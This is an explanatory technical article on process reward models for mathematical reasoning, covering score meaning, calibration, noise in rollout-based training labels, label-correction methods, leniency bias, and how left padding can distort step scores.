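# Noise and Miscalibration in Process Reward Models and the Decisions That Rely on Their Scores

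## What process reward models output and how their scores go wrong

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that gives a score, usually between 0 and 1, to each step of a solution written by a language model, called the generator. Given a mathematics problem, the generator typically writes a series of short steps, each building on the earlier ones, and gives the answer in the last. Checking these steps by hand is slow, and the right answer isn't known in advance unless the problem comes with an answer key. Many systems therefore use PRM scores in place of verified correctness to choose among solutions, decide which steps to redo, give more attempts to problems that look hard, and train generators to write steps that score well.

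PRM scores are often wrong. How much this matters depends on the decision policy, the rule that turns scores into actions. An engineer can set that rule by hand, or the system can learn it from experience. A learned policy can sometimes compensate for a noisy PRM, but no policy can do so when the scores lack the information it would need.

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a PRM with an outcome model of the same size, 72 billion parameters. The two were almost equally good at choosing the best of eight solutions, with the PRM averaging 69.3% accuracy over seven benchmarks and the outcome model 68.9%. The PRM was much better at finding the first wrong step in a solution, scoring 78.3 out of 100 compared with 38.9 for the outcome model.

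### Reading a score at a step marker

Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, describes how scoring works in the model card for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a small PRM trained on human labels for individual steps. The user splits a solution into steps and puts a special marker after each one. At each marker, the PRM computes probabilities for a positive and a negative class, and the probability of the positive class is the step score. The PRM processes text from left to right, so a step score depends only on the question and the steps up to and including that one. The question and these steps together form a prefix, so strictly speaking the PRM scores prefixes.

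The model card includes a worked example. Neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn. The next day they paint a third of them white, and the day after they add 18 more pink ones. The problem asks how many more pink flamingos than white ones there are now, and the answer is 24 (30 pink, 6 white). The sample solution describes the starting position correctly in step 1, but step 2 adds the six white birds to the pink count. Step 3 carries the mistake forward, and step 4 gives a final answer of 30. The PRM scores the four steps 0.992, 0.233, 0.680 and 0.941.

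The low score is in the right place, but the two after it are harder to interpret. Step 3 correctly adds 18 and 18 to get 36, but it relies on a false premise. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assigns correctness to prefixes rather than isolated steps because steps after the first error inherit it, and their own correctness has no clear definition. Under that convention, every prefix from step 2 onwards is wrong, so the score of 0.941 for the last one is a serious mistake.

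To judge a whole solution, a system needs an aggregation rule that turns the step scores into one score. For the flamingo solution, the minimum is 0.233, the product 0.148, the mean 0.712 and the last score 0.941. With a cut-off at 0.5, a system would reject the solution if it used the minimum or the product, and accept it if it used the mean or the last score. The product also falls as solutions get longer. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36.

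### Two meanings of one number

A step score can mean the probability that the step is correct, or it can mean the success probability, the chance that a given generator, continuing from this prefix, reaches the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues keep the two separate, reserving the name "value model" for a model that estimates future success. Others use "PRM" for either kind of model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the score as step correctness and notes in a footnote that other work treats PRMs as estimators of eventual success. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) treats them this way.

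The probability that a step is correct can differ greatly from the probability that the generator will go on to solve the problem. If a generator's first step on a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, correctly restates the given facts, a correctness score of 0.99 would be fair. But Park and colleagues measured the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at 0.42% per attempt. Restating the facts hardly changes that, so its success probability is still around 0.004. A stronger generator in the same experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 14%. The PRM receives the text of the prefix but no information about which generator will continue it, so it cannot output 0.004 for one generator and 0.14 for the other.

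Generators also sometimes recover from mistakes, so a wrong step can still be followed by a right answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, took 800 failed answers to hard problems and used a large judge model to flag the first wrong step in each. They then had the generator continue from just before the flagged step and from just after it. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after. Including the flagged step roughly halved the success rate, but the generator still sometimes reached the right answer from a prefix that probably contained an error. It also usually failed from the prefixes without the flagged step, which were presumably sound.

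What the scores mean determines which aggregation rule makes sense. If they are probabilities that individual steps are correct, taking their product or minimum is reasonable. If they are probabilities of reaching the right answer, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same prospects repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PRMs with different training labels. For labels based on rollouts (completions sampled from a partial solution to see whether they reach the right answer), the last score selected better solutions than the product or the minimum. For labels from human annotators or a language-model judge, the product and the minimum selected better solutions than the last score.

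### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well scores separate right items from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Calibration is agreement between scores and observed frequencies: of all the steps with a score near 0.8, about 80% should be right. Two measures dominate. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

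$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ items into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by score. In each bin it compares the average score, conf, with the share of right items, acc, and it weights the gaps by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

When the target is a success probability, $y_i$ is the fraction of rollouts that reach the correct answer. Lower values are better for both measures.

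A well-known flaw of ECE is that a predictor can get a perfect score without distinguishing right steps from wrong ones. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) used 1,152 solution steps, of which 11.2% contained an error. If a predictor gave every step a score of 0.888, all the steps would fall in one bin, where the average score would equal the share of right steps, and the ECE would be zero. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because it could not rank any step above another. The Brier score would reflect this failure, at 0.099 compared with 0 for a perfect predictor. As *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probability minimises it in expectation, while ECE also changes with the choice of bins. But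 when nearly all steps are right, even a useless predictor can get a low Brier score, so the score means little without the base rate.

Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. Any distortion of the scores that preserves their order leaves every ranking, and hence AUROC, unchanged, but it can make calibration arbitrarily bad. For example, Agnihotri and Kapoor had a 27-billion-parameter language model judge the steps of ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions released by Qwen in which human experts marked the earliest error. The raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.211. A correction fitted on 100 labelled solutions reduced the ECE to 0.015 and the Brier score from 0.122 to 0.058, while AUROC stayed at 0.940.

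Park and colleagues found that a PRM can be poorly calibrated but good at selecting correct solutions, or fairly well calibrated but bad at it. They drew 64 solutions per problem from the distilled Qwen model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and used a PRM to select one. A single attempt was right 75.6% of the time. Selection with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose scores were poorly calibrated as success probabilities, raised accuracy to 86.4%. Selection with ReasonEval-7B, which was fairly well calibrated, lowered it to 62.8%.

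### Noise, shifts and confident errors

PRM scores can be wrong in different ways, which a single calibration figure doesn't distinguish. Random noise scatters scores around the right value, too high for some prefixes and too low for others. Averaging repeated scores of the same prefix doesn't help, because a PRM gives the same text essentially the same score each time. A uniform shift moves all scores in one direction. Confident errors are extreme, wrong scores on particular kinds of input, though the model may be accurate on everything else.

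Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, offer a useful way to split the error. Let $r$ be the step score, $q_{\text{label}}$ the success probability under the generator that produced the training labels, and $q_{\text{use}}$ the success probability under the generator now in use. Then

$$r - q_{\text{use}} = (r - q_{\text{label}}) + (q_{\text{label}} - q_{\text{use}}).$$

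The term $r - q_{\text{label}}$ reflects imperfect training. The term $q_{\text{label}} - q_{\text{use}}$ would remain even if training were perfect, and it is positive whenever the generator in use is weaker than the one used for labelling. Qiao and colleagues examined both terms on mathematics problems with images. When the same generator was used for labelling and in use, errors on familiar problems scattered around zero, but errors on a held-out geometry set were much larger. When the generator in use was weaker, errors tended towards overestimation, more so on unfamiliar problems. That last comparison mixes the two terms, because training error is also worse on unfamiliar problems.

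This overestimation is systematic but not uniform. A weak generator can finish a nearly complete solution about as reliably as a strong one, but it falls behind when much work remains. Scores are therefore inflated slightly for some prefixes and greatly for others, which can also change how the prefixes rank. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) also describe the opposite error in *Beyond the Frontier*, where a prefix that the generator has a good chance of completing gets a low score because of noisy labels or poor generalisation.

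Confident errors are easiest to see when results are broken down by type of input. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's own judge model scored a complete answer above 0.9, the answer was right 87% to 94% of the time in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% of the time in programming. They attribute the gap to the model reading code without running it, so it cannot see the edge case that breaks the code. PRMs are weak at judging flawed solutions that happen to end in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues collected 259 such cases at olympiad level. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an early PRM with rollout labels, identified the faulty step in 14.7% of them, and their own 7-billion-parameter model did so in 56.0%.

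Once a system applies a threshold, the score below which it treats a step as wrong, each of these errors becomes either a false accept, where the verifier treats a wrong step or answer as right, or a false reject, where it treats a right one as wrong. (Ye and colleagues use "false positive" more narrowly, for a right answer reached by flawed reasoning.) On the olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM flagged at least one step as wrong in 17% of the flawless solutions. It failed to locate the first error in 45% of the flawed ones, either because it flagged the wrong step or because it missed the error entirely. On grade-school problems the figures were 4% and 28%. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. It does little against confident errors, because those wrong steps score as high as the best right ones.

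### Four decisions that use the scores

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the uses of PRMs into guiding a generator while it runs and training it by reinforcement learning. Guidance involves several kinds of decision, which are best considered separately because they need different things from a score.

One use of PRM scores is to rank candidate solutions. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N complete solutions to a problem, the PRM scores each one, and the system returns the solution with the highest aggregate score. Beam search ranks unfinished solutions. At each step, the generator proposes several continuations of every surviving prefix, the PRM scores them all, and the system keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring prefixes.

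Another decision is whether to accept a step or redo it. *TRIM* (2026) describes a simple version of stepwise routing, in which a cheap model writes a step, a PRM scores it, and a stronger model rewrites it if the score is below a threshold. The score's level matters here because it is compared with a fixed threshold rather than with other scores. Developers can tune the threshold, though. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) follows a benchmark protocol that tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best results on validation data, which corrects for a uniform shift in the scores without changing the PRM.

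A score used to set a sampling budget must meet a stricter standard, because the system treats it as a success probability and uses it to calculate how many attempts a problem needs. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, warn that inflated scores make such systems sample too little on hard problems. Finally, training uses the score as a reward and adjusts the generator's weights to increase it.

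This example shows how one set of wrong scores affects each decision. Three partial solutions, A, B and C, have true success probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but a PRM scores them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The threshold is 0.5. The budget rule treats each score as the true success probability and draws enough independent completions for a 90% chance that at least one is right.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
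| True success probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Step score | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Rank by truth / by score | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Threshold 0.5 on truth / on score | redo / keep | redo / keep | keep / keep |
| Completions needed / drawn | 11 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Chance of a right answer among those drawn | 36% | 64% | 60% |

The ranking doesn't change, so best-of-N or beam search would choose C either way. The threshold accepts all three, including A, which fails four times out of five. The budget rule draws 5 completions where 19 were needed and misses its 90% target on all three, most of all on the hardest.

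Training falls in between. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a reinforcement-learning method that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward. A, B and C would get −0.2, 0 and +0.2 if the rewards were the true values, but they get −0.1, 0 and +0.1 when the rewards are the scores. The inflation cancels, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, but half as strongly. Variants that also divide by the spread within the group would remove that difference too.

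All three scores in the example equal 0.6 plus half the true probability. A policy that learns from outcomes can learn this formula, or find by trial that 0.85 is a better cut-off than 0.5. But suppose the PRM gives 0.8 to two prefixes, one with a true success probability of 0.2 and the other of 0.6. A rule that uses only the score cannot treat them differently, however many outcomes it learns from. A policy could tell them apart only with further information, such as the scores of earlier steps or the step's position in the solution, and only if that information differs between the two.

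## Errors inherited from training labels

A PRM learns from solutions with labelled steps, so systematic errors in the labels carry over into its scores. Human annotators give the most dependable labels, but hard mathematics needs experts, who are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often label steps using rollouts, which require only an answer key. However, these labels record whether a generator went on to reach the right answer rather than whether the step was correct.

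### Labelling a step by rollout

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for labelling solution steps that much later work has copied. It starts with a problem that has a known answer and a solution split into steps. For each step, a model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and writes several independent endings. A program compares the endings' final answers with the answer key, but nobody checks the step itself. The step's hard label is 1 if at least one ending reached the right answer and 0 if none did. Its soft label is the fraction that did. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems this way, with eight endings per step.

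A correct step gets a hard label of 0 when every rollout from it fails. If much work remains after the step and the completer's success probability is 0.2, all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, producing a false reject. An incorrect step gets a label of 1 when the completer recovers in at least one rollout, either by correcting the mistake or by making another that cancels it. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's test, a generator still succeeded 6.9% of the time after a step that probably contained an error. At that rate, the probability that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds and produces a false accept is $1 - 0.931^8 \approx 0.44$.

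More rollouts make one of these errors rarer and the other more common:

| Rollouts per step | Right step with success probability 0.2 gets label 0 | Wrong step with success probability 0.069 gets label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 25% |
| 8 | 17% | 44% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 90% |

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false accepts. Soft labels moved closer to the hand labels with more rollouts, but they converge on the completer's success probability, so a correct step on a hard problem still gets a low value.

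A PRM trained on such labels reproduces their errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind from a PRM trained on rollout labels. The PRM gives a score of 0.403 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, and 0.889 to a step in another solution that treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime.

Rollouts are even less suited to showing whether one particular step helped or hurt, because this requires comparing two noisy estimates, one from before the step and one from after. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, calculated that detecting a change of 0.05 in success probability takes about 1,600 rollouts from each of the two prefixes, for an 80% chance of detection. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives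 nearly the same number when both are close to 0.5 and the significance level is 5%:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570.$$

That is about 200 times the eight rollouts used in *Math-Shepherd*. With 16 rollouts per prefix, Xiong and colleagues could distinguish only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighbouring steps from noise, depending on the generator. In one solution, the estimated success probability fell from 0.891 to 0.188 without a statistically clear drop at any single step. They therefore gave a negative label only to the step where the total fall from the start became statistically clear, and left doubtful steps and everything after the fall unlabelled. When they also gave negative labels to all the later steps with low estimates, the accuracy of the system using the resulting verifier dropped from 64.6% to 57.1% on contest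 problems. Many of those later steps presumably had low estimates only because of earlier mistakes.

### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

Measuring the harm from bad labels requires a test set whose labels come from another source. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one, drawn from four public problem sets: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad-level). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and one of the twelve then re-divided all of them so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution, with access to a reference solution. Three people read each solution at first, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because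 no three annotators agreed, so the hardest cases to judge are probably under-represented.

A PRM must either name the step with the earliest error or declare the whole solution correct, which requires a cut-off for its scores. Its result is the F1 score, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions and its accuracy $b$ on flawless ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on flawless solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a PRM that accepts nearly everything scores low. One PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data passed 95% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Its F1 is 7.7, while an ordinary average would be 49.5.

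The annotations also undermine rollout labelling's assumption that a correct final answer indicates that the steps before it are correct. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen team, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources and tested each on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the judge labels by classifying each step as correct or incorrect. The human labels came from PRM800K, a public set of annotated solutions to MATH problems.

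| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

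Comparing rollout labels with judge labels on Qwen's data is the cleanest test, because only the labels differ. Rollout labels were better on grade-school problems, where a competent completer seldom fails after a correct step. They were much worse on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on rollout labels flagged an error in 46% of the flawless solutions and correctly located the first error in 12% of the flawed ones. The PRM trained on judge labels did so in 5% and 22%. The human-labelled data differ in other ways too, including which model wrote the solutions. Still, the PRM trained on them was the best at checking steps, despite having the smallest training set, and its advantage carried over to problems harder than any in that set.

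Best-of-8 accuracy gives almost the opposite result. Qwen's rollout labels come first and human labels third, with all four results within 1.6 points. None of the PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. Anyone using only best-of-8 would conclude that the source of the labels hardly matters, or that rollouts are best. Wang and colleagues had relied on best-of-N when they reported that their PRM outperformed one trained on PRM800K.

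Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by the fact that best-of-N evaluation credits a correct final answer even when the reasoning is flawed. A PRM that correctly gives flawed reasoning a low score can therefore do worse on it. They also found signs that some PRMs base their scores mostly on the answer. For four public PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The test may even have understated how well PRMs trained on rollout labels select solutions, because it multiplied the step scores together, and these PRMs select better by their last score.

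The right training labels therefore depend on the decision the PRM's scores will inform. Rollout labels may be good enough for choosing among finished answers, but a system that redoes individual steps needs a PRM that can identify which step is wrong.

### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Rollout labels and model-judge labels contain somewhat different errors, so Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the two labels agreed on the first incorrect step or agreed that there was none. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the filtered set did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. In best-of-8, the differences were again marginal.

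The filter also changed which kind of rollout label worked better. On 3 million unfiltered solutions, hard and soft labels gave similar results. After filtering had reduced the set to 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better. The team argues that a step is either right or wrong, so a soft label of 0.4 on a right step trains the PRM to score it too low. They also tried stricter hard labels, which required more than a set number of the eight rollouts to succeed, and varied that number from one to seven. Results got worse as the number rose. Stricter labels reduce false accepts but turn more right steps on hard problems into negatives, and in this experiment the harm outweighed the benefit.

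Qwen's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained with hard labels and the filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8. It did much better than the PRM trained on human labels, but it was trained on more than five times as much data. It also beat the judge that helped label its training data. The judge scored 61.2 even with majority voting over eight attempts. This is possible because requiring labellers to agree removes many errors that only one of them makes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a newer method beats Qwen's PRM on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but Qwen's still has the best overall result in that comparison. The paper also trained a PRM on pseudo-labels, an automatic substitute for step annotation, and it scored very low.

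The filter cannot remove errors that rollouts and the judge share, and both probably accept flawed reasoning when it reaches the right answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took solved mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer. They deleted a step, shuffled the order, removed a premise from the question or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the results. GPT-5 detected a problem in 51.6% of cases and the best model, Claude Fable 5, in 83.4%, although all nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. In many cases the reasoning models had worked out the answer themselves and then excused the reasoning because the answer matched. PRMs failed in similar ways.

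False accepts in rollout labels also come from flawed steps followed by right answers. If the judge passes such a step because the final answer is right, the two labels agree and the error stays in the training set. But the figures from Sun and colleagues don't directly give the filter's error rate, because a deleted step is a different kind of flaw from a miscalculation, and human graders were also close to chance at noticing deleted steps.

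### Correcting labels instead of discarding them

Xie and colleagues keep all the solutions and try to correct the labels. They start with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps in total, with hard labels based on eight rollouts per step. Their method treats false accepts and false rejects separately.

To reduce false accepts, a judge model checks whether each rollout that reached the right answer contains a later step that explicitly revises or contradicts the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for the tested step. In the example with 481, a rollout that later factors the number correctly would no longer count as evidence that it is prime. The step keeps its positive label only if some other rollout reached the right answer without such a correction.

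This filter can turn a positive label into a negative one but never the reverse, so false rejects remain. To correct these, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels and compare its score $r$ for each training step with the current label $y$. Where $|r - y|$ exceeds a tolerance $\delta$, they replace the label with the score. They then retrain and repeat, lowering $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 and finally 0.1. At 0.1, an original label of 1 survives only if the PRM scores the step at 0.9 or higher.

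Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the rounds of retraining. The final score matches that of the PRM trained on human labels in the Qwen study, although the base models and data differ. Best-of-8 accuracy with a 14-billion-parameter generator rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). The final PRM was still weak on the hard problems in Omni-MATH, where it located the first error in 33% of flawed solutions and flagged an error in 38% of flawless ones.

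This method's judge has less to do than the Qwen filter's, because it only decides whether later text retracts a step, not whether the step is correct. A judge with 7 billion parameters produced labels about as good as those from one twice its size, which suggests that the task is fairly easy. But the correction works only if the repair is visible. If a rollout silently uses the right value, or reaches the right answer through a second mistake, the judge has no revision to detect and the false accept remains. If the judge mistakes a rephrasing of a sound step for a revision, it discards good evidence and may create a false reject.

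The retraining stage relies on a stronger assumption, that when the PRM and a label strongly disagree, the label is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise is left after the judge's corrections. But in their own check against human labels, label accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 69.3% with the completer and judge they used for training, so about three labels in ten still disagreed with the annotators. The improvement from retraining suggests that many of the remaining errors were irregular enough for the PRM to average them out. A regular error, such as always marking a certain kind of unjustified claim as correct, would produce no disagreement between the PRM and its labels, so retraining would not remove it.

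### Why PRMs favour high scores

Accurate labels don't guarantee balanced errors. To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to include a particular kind of flaw, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a confidently stated falsehood. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved the changes in over 92% of them.

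Several PRMs accepted most flawed steps as well as nearly all sound ones. ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5% of the sound steps and 21.2% of the flawed ones, and an 8-billion-parameter PRM from the RLHFlow project correctly judged 95.0% and 13.0%. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a critic, was more balanced at 82.9% and 58.2%. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM rejected most steps of both kinds, scoring 30.1% and 79.7%. The benchmark counts redundant steps as flawed even when they are mathematically correct. A PRM that scores only correctness will accept those steps, so some of the apparent leniency comes from a difference in definitions.

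*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces the leniency of PRMs to an imbalance in their training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a single error makes a solution wrong while the correct steps before it are still labelled correct. Standard training compares the PRM's score for each step separately with that step's label, so a PRM that is unsure does better in training if it leans towards the more common label, "correct".

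Their main test case fits this account only indirectly. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM wrongly accepted 69.3% of the flawed steps in PRMBench, but it was trained on Qwen's filtered data, not PRM800K. That data is probably imbalanced too, because Qwen's labelling procedure drops every step after the first error, which leaves at most one wrong step per solution.

The remedy, called PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair follow the same prefix $p$, and one, $s^+$, is a better continuation than the other, $s^-$. The loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

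$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(p, s^+) - r(p, s^-)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher and shrinks as the right one pulls ahead. Every pair contains one of each, so the imbalance disappears.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong continuations of the current prefix. For example, stating the roots of a quadratic before doing the algebra counts as wrong because it comes too early, even though the roots may be correct. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. They trained on easier pairs first, gradually introduced harder ones, and left out pairs in which the wrong step already scored higher.

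On PRMBench, PRISM reduced false accepts from 69.3% to 47.1% of flawed steps but raised false rejects from 4.3% to 12.7% of sound steps. The paired loss alone, on a small set of 12,000 pairs, reduced false accepts to 61.1%. Standard training with the extra data reduced them only to 67.0%, so the added examples helped mainly in combination with the paired loss. Raising the threshold would also reduce false accepts and increase false rejects, but PRISM had a better balance of the two across the thresholds tested, so its gain is more than a uniform shift in scores. Some of the new false rejects may come from the early-step pairs, which teach the PRM to penalise true statements for being out of order.

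Agrawal and colleagues defend the exchange with a result about best-of-N. Suppose a generator's solutions are right with probability $p$, and a verifier either accepts or rejects each one. It accepts a share $\alpha$ of the wrong solutions and rejects a share $\beta$ of the right ones. With enough samples there is always something to accept, and the system's accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right:

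$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

They work out the two extreme cases. If there are no false rejects ($\beta = 0$), false accepts still limit accuracy. With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, it cannot exceed 83%, however many solutions the generator writes. If there are no false accepts ($\alpha = 0$), the limit is 100%, and false rejects only increase the number of samples needed. They conclude that false accepts matter more than false rejects.

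When both errors occur, as they do in every PRM discussed here, false rejects also lower the ceiling. The relevant measure is the ratio $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, the verifier's acceptance rate for correct items divided by its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. PRISM raises this ratio from 1.4 to 1.9 for single steps, so its exchange is favourable even by this stricter measure. In tests on mathematics and programming problems, it improved accuracy by up to 33% in best-of-N and 22% in beam search, but the gains were uneven when its scores were used as a training reward.

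## Padding and other errors in the scoring setup

A PRM trained on good labels can still give bad scores if the software around it prepares the text wrongly. *TRIM*, the work on stepwise routing, used such an error deliberately to test routing policies on noisy scores. It left the PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, unchanged but put filler tokens to the left of the text instead of on the recommended right side, and reports that this added significant noise to the step scores. A learned routing policy handled the noisy scores much better than a fixed threshold did. *TRIM* doesn't explain why the side matters, but the way language models process several texts at once suggests an answer.

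### How filler can get into a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Graphics processors work fastest when they process many texts at once, in a batch arranged as a table with one row per text. All the rows must have the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with meaningless tokens, called padding.

Inside the model, each token gathers information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. Most text generators, and the PRMs built from them, use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and on tokens to its left. The software can also supply an attention mask, a second table with 1 for real tokens and 0 for filler. If $z_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and $m_j$ is the mask value of token $j$, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

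$$w_{ij} = \frac{m_j\,e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} m_k\,e^{z_{ik}}} \qquad (j \le i).$$

Suppose a batch holds two solutions, A with two steps and B with one. To keep the table small, the question, each step and the scoring marker after it are each one token long.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | question | step 1 | marker | step 2 | marker |
| B, right padding | question | step 1 | marker | filler | filler |
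| B, left padding | filler | filler | question | step 1 | marker |

With right padding, B's marker is in column 3 and the sum in the formula covers columns 1 to 3. These are the tokens it would cover if B were alone, so the filler cannot affect the score, whatever the mask contains. With left padding, the marker is in column 5 and the sum covers all five columns. A correct mask sets the two filler terms to zero and restores the right result. Without the mask, the filler would take 40% of the weight if all five tokens were equally relevant. The filler would also alter the values computed for the question and the step, which the next layer would use.

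Solution A needs no padding, so its scores are right in every case. The error affects only the shorter solutions, and its size depends on the length of the longest solution in the batch. It also varies within a solution. If a 600-token solution had 200 filler tokens in front of it and all attention weights were equal, a marker 200 tokens into the solution would draw half its input from filler, and a marker at the end would draw a quarter. Real attention weights aren't equal, so these shares are only illustrative, but they show how a deterministic fault could look like random noise.

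Left padding can also cause errors by shifting position numbers. If the software counts from the edge of the table, B's question starts at position 3 instead of position 1. Qwen2.5 models use rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens, so shifting the whole text changes only rounding. The shift would be more likely to affect scores in a model with a separate learned vector for each position.

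*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of unmasked filler by putting up to 128 filler tokens in front of prompts to ten chat models and setting the mask to treat them as real text. The internal activations of several models drifted, and the quality of their output fell. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B answered sensibly after four filler tokens, returned nothing after eight and wrote gibberish after sixteen. Qwen2.5-1.5B's output also became much worse, while the Gemma models held up well. Himelstein and colleagues did not single out the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the closest relative of *TRIM*'s PRM in the test, as badly affected, which weakens the case a little. But a PRM outputs a probability, and a disturbance too small to change which word a model writes could still move that probability from 0.6 to 0.4.

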